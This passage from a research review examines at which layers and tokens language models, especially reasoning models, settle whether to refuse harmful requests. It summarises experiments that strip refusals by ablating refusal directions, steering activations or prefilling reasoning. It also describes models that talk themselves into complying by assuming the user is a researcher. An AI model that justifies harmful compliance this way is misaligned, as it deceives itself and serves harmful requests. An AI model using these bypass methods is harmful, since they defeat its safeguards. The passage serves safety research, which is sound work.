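Later work has explained the pattern and shown that different training can change it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that if a model tends to continue a text as it began, the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens, even over many steps. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text much further into a reply than standard preference training did. At tokens 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write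 an assessment before its answer, and the largest changes in the model's predictions then come near the token that states the verdict.

The harm signal evidently also persists after the opening, while the model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted replies partway through with the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The longer the reply had run, the easier it was to tell harmful replies from harmless ones at those tokens. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

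Even in a model that answers at once, the form of the expected answer can affect whether a refusal develops. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions, using a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. For open questions, the probability of the first word of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11, at a relative depth of 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.31 in Qwen3-8B. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the refusal word never rose, while that of the correct letter jumped at layers 15 to 18 in Llama (relative depth 0.47 to 0.56) and 22 to 25 in Qwen (relative depth 0.61 to 0.69).

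Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled ten attention heads that promote the letters in Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from just under 1% to about 5%. This suggests some competition, but most of the suppression of refusal must have another source.

### One request, several lines of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can form at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied four of these models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to reason by imitating larger models. GPT-OSS-20B learned partly through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about written safety policies.

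The experimenters used 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each one, the model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers to follow each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, the choice of chain wouldn't matter. If it depended on the reasoning, answers that followed the same chain would agree more closely than answers to the same request in general. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, which would be 0.5 for an even split between 0 and 1:

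| Model | Same request | Same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages probably overstate the effect in the first three models, because groups of five answers vary less than all 25 do even if the reasoning makes no difference. For example, if one answer in 25 complies and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all the answers but averages only 0.08 within the five groups. But this effect of group size can't explain a drop as large as GPT-OSS-20B's, or the clearest individual cases. For one request to the Llama-based model, the five chains led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all the answers that followed a given chain had the same score.

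Those cases are a serious problem for the claim that the middle layers decide refusals while the model reads the request. The request was the same each time, so the model's activations while reading it were the same in every layer. Those activations can only have set the probability of a refusal. The randomly chosen words in the reasoning determined whether a given run ended in a refusal or an answer.

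Consistent refusal of a request doesn't show that the model decided to refuse before it began reasoning, because every chain of reasoning could lead to refusal.

### How early the reasoning settles it

To find where the outcome became fixed, the experimenters cut chains of thought off after each sentence and had the model finish each truncated chain ten times. For both the Llama-based model and GPT-OSS-20B, they used 32 requests for which different chains had led to opposite outcomes. In the Llama-based model, the outcome was usually settled early, often by the end of the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it gradually became more predictable. Because the requests were selected this way, the results show how reasoning affects the outcome when it does, but not how often that happens.

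Small differences in the first sentence could change the result. For one request about identity theft, completions averaged a score of 0.00 over 15 samples when the opening described someone asking the question, and 0.98 when it treated the question as the model's own. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the Qwen-based model, which had learned from the same teacher. Perhaps mentioning someone asking leads the model to keep considering the user's purpose, but other openings don't fit this pattern as well, and the models may have copied the behavior from their teacher.

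Reasoning models can also write out an estimate of the user's intent. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that recognise a request as harmful and then justify complying, for example by assuming that the user is a researcher. If such sentences affect whether the model refuses, the written reasoning does part of what the middle-layer account attributes to an internal representation.

### A single direction in reasoning models

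*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also tested whether one refusal direction controls these models, as it does many ordinary chat models. It computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the reasoning, then removed each from every layer and token. The table shows the share of 487 test requests that each model refused, with the layer that supplied the direction and its relative depth:

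| Model | Normal | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% (layer 15, 0.47) | 0.4% (layer 23, 0.72) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% (layer 17, 0.61) | 3.9% (layer 21, 0.75) |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% (layer 17, 0.47) | 7.5% (layer 23, 0.64) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% (layer 15, 0.63) | 3.5% (layer 19, 0.79) |

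The paper concludes that the method is less reliable in reasoning models than in models that don't reason. This is hard to see in these figures but clearer in a smaller test on 24 requests that all four models had always refused, where average compliance scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. However, the score also penalises vague answers, and the test included no ordinary chat models. The side effects are better evidence of a difference. Removing the reasoning direction lowered scores on most tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little such damage in chat models.

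In all four models, the prompt direction came from the middle third of the layers and the reasoning direction came from a deeper layer. The two directions also had little in common in most models. This would fit a harm or refusal signal that forms at mid-depth during reading and a different signal that takes over during reasoning. But each source layer is only the one that worked best, as with the directions Arditi and colleagues chose.

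### Changing the reasoning and the activations separately

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused, steered it away from refusal, and varied what happened to its reasoning:

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original text kept | 39% |
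| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Text written under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helped sustain many refusals, since the same steering worked much better without it. Reasoning written under steering could also reproduce about half of the effect in an unmodified model. Refusal therefore depends on both the text and the activations. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers' preferred classifier for labelling replies agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 examples, and they tested only one model.

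In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning text can change whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson supplied the beginning of the model's reasoning. When that text treated the request as harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When it treated the request as acceptable, the model no longer refused six of the ten harmful requests it had refused before, or five of the ten in a repeat. The samples are tiny, but they show that the outcome can still change after the model has read the request.

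### Two accounts of when the signal drops

Some reasoning models detect that a request is harmful but still answer it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) applied a refusal probe along the whole chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The fall was larger in deeper layers, and better-aligned models showed little or no fall. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that most reduced the score brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. This is causal evidence that processing near the end of the reasoning and in the deeper layers influences refusal.

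Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a sharp fall at the start of the reasoning instead, at the first token the model writes. Both teams tested the Llama-based and Qwen-based DeepSeek models, so the difference probably comes from how they measured refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared each model with a relative that doesn't reason. At its first token, the relative is usually starting a refusal, while the reasoning model writes "Okay" or "Alright" even when it will refuse later, so much of the gap between them may reflect those words. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered, so its high score during the reasoning could mean that it detected harm in the request, not an intention to refuse.

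The first token affects the outcome, whatever the projection measures. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based one. Longer phrases did not consistently work better. Testing a neutral word in the same place would help show whether the word's meaning mattered or only the absence of "Okay".

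### Harm, mismatch and refusal in GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B is the larger of two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented in 2026, steered this model and replaced parts of its reasoning. It identified three separable directions in the residual stream:

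- *Harmful*: how harmful the request appears before the model deliberates. Steering along it changed refusal smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's general ability.
- *Mismatch*: whether the reasoning fits the prompt. Steering against it made the model comply abruptly, and steering along it produced self-doubt and circular reasoning.
- *Refusal*: the usual contrast between refused and answered requests. It separated the two groups best, but steering along it worked poorly and sent the model into endless deliberation.

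The study interprets the mismatch direction as a control on whether the written reasoning overrides the initial harm signal. Changing the mismatch signal and the reasoning together overcame refusals that neither change overcame alone, which supports this interpretation. A simpler reading is that the direction tracks how unusual the text is, since reasoning that doesn't fit its prompt is unusual. Either way, the refusal direction that works well in ordinary chat models is a poor control here. GPT-OSS-20B behaves similarly. When *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* removed GPT-OSS-20B's prompt direction, 39.9% of the model's outputs on the 24-request test never finished, up from 2.4%.

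### What carries over to reasoning models

Several findings about the depth at which refusal is decided hold only for models that answer immediately. In those models, the first word is a reasonable proxy for the whole reply, and the last template token is a reasonable place to look for the decision. In a reasoning model, that token comes before the reasoning, so the layer at which patching it stops working may show only where the start of the reasoning is determined.

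These findings are compatible with the claim that a harm signal forms in the middle layers while the model reads the prompt. It is less clear whether that signal acts during reading, because the steering and ablation experiments that used prompt directions changed the activations at every token, including the reasoning tokens. In Sarvam-30B, a harm signal added only during reading had no lasting effect.

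Chains of thought also provide a better minimal pair than a request about a bomb and a request about a cake, because two chains for the same request can end differently, one in refusal and the other in compliance. An experimenter could patch activations between them at the tokens that close the reasoning, while the request's topic and harmfulness stay the same. If patching the middle layers changed the outcome, that would support a revised claim that those layers help decide refusals by processing the model's own text as well as the user's.

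Models that loop through the same layers several times for each token give some independent evidence that recognising harm takes less computation than refusing. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its ability to detect harm after one loop, but only 16% of its refusal measure. It also lost about 60% of its ability on other tasks, so some of the drop in refusal was due to general damage. After two loops, harm detection was at its full level and the refusal measure was at 78%.
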